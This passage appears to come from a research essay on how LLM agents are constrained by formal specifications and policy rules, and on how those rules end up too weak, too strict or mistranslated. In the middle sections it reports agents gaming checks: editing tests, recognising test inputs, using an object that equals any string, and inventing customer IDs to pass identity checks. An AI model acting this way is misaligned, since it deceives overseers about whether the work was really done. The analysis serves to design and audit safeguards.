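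Requiring the answer to contain at least one name would be too strict, because it would forbid an honest refusal. An agent that couldn't find the function might then name any file it had opened. A better solution is to allow refusals but count them separately from answers.

Language models also tend to write weak rules. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example `assert len(intervals) >= 0`, which is true of every list. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a subtler example, a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The model's specification requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, and it excludes inputs such as `+`. The verifier accepts the method, but it would also accept one that returned `A` for every input.

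Rules that require nothing seem to be much rarer than rules that require too little. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by models writing Dafny specifications. The specification was too weak in 60 of them, the verifier couldn't complete the proof in 51, and the specification was trivial in only 4. A check for trivial rules would therefore miss most of the weak ones.

Agarwal and colleagues measured such errors on 581 programming-contest problems. Each model had to write input and output conditions for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The researchers tested these conditions on valid and invalid examples, including inputs that contestants had written to break each other's programs. The table divides the specifications by the tests they failed:

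| Model | Passed every test | Accepted all valid examples but also an invalid one | Rejected a valid example or didn't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 18.8% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 7.6% | 41.3% |

Without the invalid examples, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%. The researchers also had it write an ordinary Python program for 187 problems where its specification was wrong, and 153 of those programs were correct, so not all its errors came from misunderstanding the problem. Newer models may write better specifications, but being able to solve a task doesn't guarantee being able to specify it.

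A model can also copy a mistake from existing code into the rule. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, had three models, including GPT-5.5, write specifications from a written task and a C program that might not do what the task required. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A faithful specification makes the verifier reject a wrong program, but some of the models' specifications let wrong programs pass, either because they were too weak or because they described what the program did instead of what the task required. For example, if a program should return the largest number in an array but returns the last one, a specification of the second kind would require the last one. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem.

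SEVerA has some protection against weak local rules written by its planner, because the proof of the developer's specification fails if those rules are too weak. It has no comparable protection against a weak specification from the developer.

### Why agents move to the next shortcut

Closing one gap in a weak rule may only lead the agent to exploit another. Suppose a coding agent can pass the tests honestly on 40% of its tasks. It can pass on 90% by editing the tests, and on 80% by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. A search for the highest score selects an agent that edits the tests. If the rule bans only editing, the search selects an agent that recognizes the inputs. It selects one that does the tasks honestly only if the rule bans both shortcuts.

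GPT-5 used another shortcut that a ban on editing tests wouldn't stop, an object that compared as equal to any string. DafnyPro's rule is harder to get around because it allows only new annotations instead of listing forbidden edits.

Customer-service agents also look for ways around the checks. Dantas and colleagues summarize Sah's experiments on τ-bench, where checks blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks while following the rules. Agents invented customer IDs to pass the identity check, and when the system blocked one forbidden action, they tried others. This evidence comes from a single study. Agent-C's rule for opening an order is stricter than a check that the agent has supplied an ID, because it also requires that the customer the agent found owns the order.

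### Rules that are too strict

A rule often becomes too strict when its author has only one way of doing the task in mind. Soteria has an optional mode that permits only the calls listed at the current step of the plan. He et al. describe a customer who wants to cancel one reservation and look up another. When the plan reaches the cancellation, this mode blocks the lookup, although a lookup changes nothing and breaks no airline rule. Soteria's normal mode allows it.

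Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, provide some of the most striking figures. They had a language model translate a hospital policy of 88 rules into Cedar, a language for access rules, and added restrictions taken from an existing guard. They then replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of tasks with electronic medical records. These are the results for ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to change a record:

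| Tools in the recorded runs | Runs with an attempted change | Runs the new rules would block |
|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| A separate tool for each type of request | 84 | 79 (94.0%) |
| The same tools with handwritten checks | 86 | 85 (98.8%) |

The handwritten checks covered 23 of the 88 rules, and the runs in the last row broke none of those 23. Mondl and colleagues interpret the remaining blocks as evidence that their translation covers more of the policy. But the replay gives only a block rate, which doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes. Suppose people judge 80 of 100 recorded runs acceptable, and a rule blocks 15 of the bad runs and 10 of the acceptable ones. The block rate is 25%, while the false-block rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

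The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before changing a record. MedAgentBench has no safety policy of its own, so an agent can complete its tasks without either step. Some blocks may therefore have been correct under the new policy, and an agent might have recovered by asking for confirmation. But if nobody was there to confirm, the agent could never change a record. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure the effect on task completion, but they warn that rules that are too narrow can make an agent so much less useful that developers turn the protection off.

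A guard can greatly reduce task completion. ToolGuard halved GPT 5.4's success on permitted airline changes, though that drop doesn't show how many calls ToolGuard wrongly blocked.

### Rules that mean something different from the policy

A mistranslated rule can be too weak and too strict at once. The shop's policy requires that if the agent opens an order, it has already identified the customer. Reversing the two parts would require that if the agent has identified a customer, it must open an order. This reversed rule is too weak because it lets the agent open orders without identifying anyone, and too strict because it makes the agent open an order for an identified customer who only wants to change an address.

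*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists such reversals among translation errors, along with confusing "all" and "some". The reversal category comes from a study of 604,000 incorrect translations by students, so people make this mistake too.

He and colleagues still had to correct and add rules while auditing Soteria's results, despite their clause-by-clause check. Such a check can find a missing rule, but it can miss an incorrect formula for a clause.

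Mistaken rules affect Soteria's scores because the researchers used the same rules to control its agents and to grade all the systems. Soteria's 100% conformance means that its agents obeyed the formulas, which may differ from the policy. A mistaken rule also affects the systems differently. Suppose an unguarded agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, and in 5 of those 60 the only rule it breaks is a mistaken one. Its compliant success falls to 55. Soteria's agent has to obey the mistaken rule, so it never loses points for breaking it, though it may complete fewer tasks.

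Errors in the formal rules can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 completed far more retail tasks with Soteria than without enforcement, because the unguarded agent's raw completion doesn't depend on those rules. Comparisons of compliant success are less reliable. If He and colleagues reran the agents after correcting the rules, the rules may fit these tasks better than they would fit new tasks. If they only rescored the old runs, they graded the agents on different rules from those the agents had worked under. Testing the final rules on new tasks would avoid both problems.

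Agent-C provides evidence that a model can write usable rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy and tested the result with Qwen3-8B. Conformance was 100% and compliant success was 42.1%, the same as with handwritten rules. Claude's rules included some unnecessary checks, but these evidently did no harm on these tasks. The equal success rates are good evidence that the rules weren't much too strict. Perfect conformance is informative only if the researchers graded the runs by the handwritten rules, because agents always conform to rules that a checker enforces perfectly. The test covered only one policy and one agent model.

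### How often translations are wrong

A formula can have valid syntax and still mean the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations had valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the correct meaning in only 24.8%. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

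A more recent study, *Beyond Compilation* (2026), still found a gap when it tested translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Of its agent's translations, 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% were faithful to the original. Error messages from Lean helped the agent more than anything else, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled with their help had the wrong meaning.

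Automatic grading may overstate how many errors the newest models make. When GPT-5.2 graded two newer models, it rejected 54 translations, but a review found translation errors in only 4 of them, so most of the rejections were apparently the grader's mistakes.

Rules for agents can be simpler than mathematics. *ActPlane* (2026) translated 607 agent policies into rules that an operating system can enforce. All the translations compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. Because compiling doesn't prove that a rule is correct, two language-model agents cross-checked every policy, and people reviewed a random sample of 100.

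Better translation also can't fix an unclear policy. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a rule can fail validation because the original policy is ambiguous. Someone then has to decide what the policy should require.

### Signs that a rule is hurting the agent

When a system often uses its fallback, the model may be weak or the rule may be too strict. A developer can find out which by reading the outputs that the checker rejected. If a person who knows the policy would have accepted many of them, the rule needs correcting.

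Another sign is an agent repeatedly hitting the same block. If the agent has already taken the step given in the error message, the rule or the message is probably wrong. Counting blocks per rule helps locate the problem. In Mondl and colleagues' replay, the two most active rules fired 416 times each, while ten others fired four times or fewer.

A drop in raw completion under enforcement is the most direct sign that a rule is wrong. To measure it, the developer has to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without enforcement, and score requests the agent should carry out separately from requests it should refuse. A drop doesn't prove that the rule is wrong, because some of the lost completions may have depended on serious violations. The developer has to read those runs and decide whether each violation mattered.

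A weak rule may produce none of these signs. The agent can conform perfectly and rarely be blocked while refusing more requests or using a shortcut that the rule permits. To detect this, a developer can test whether the checker rejects outputs already known to be bad. Asking a language model to review the rule isn't enough. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49.
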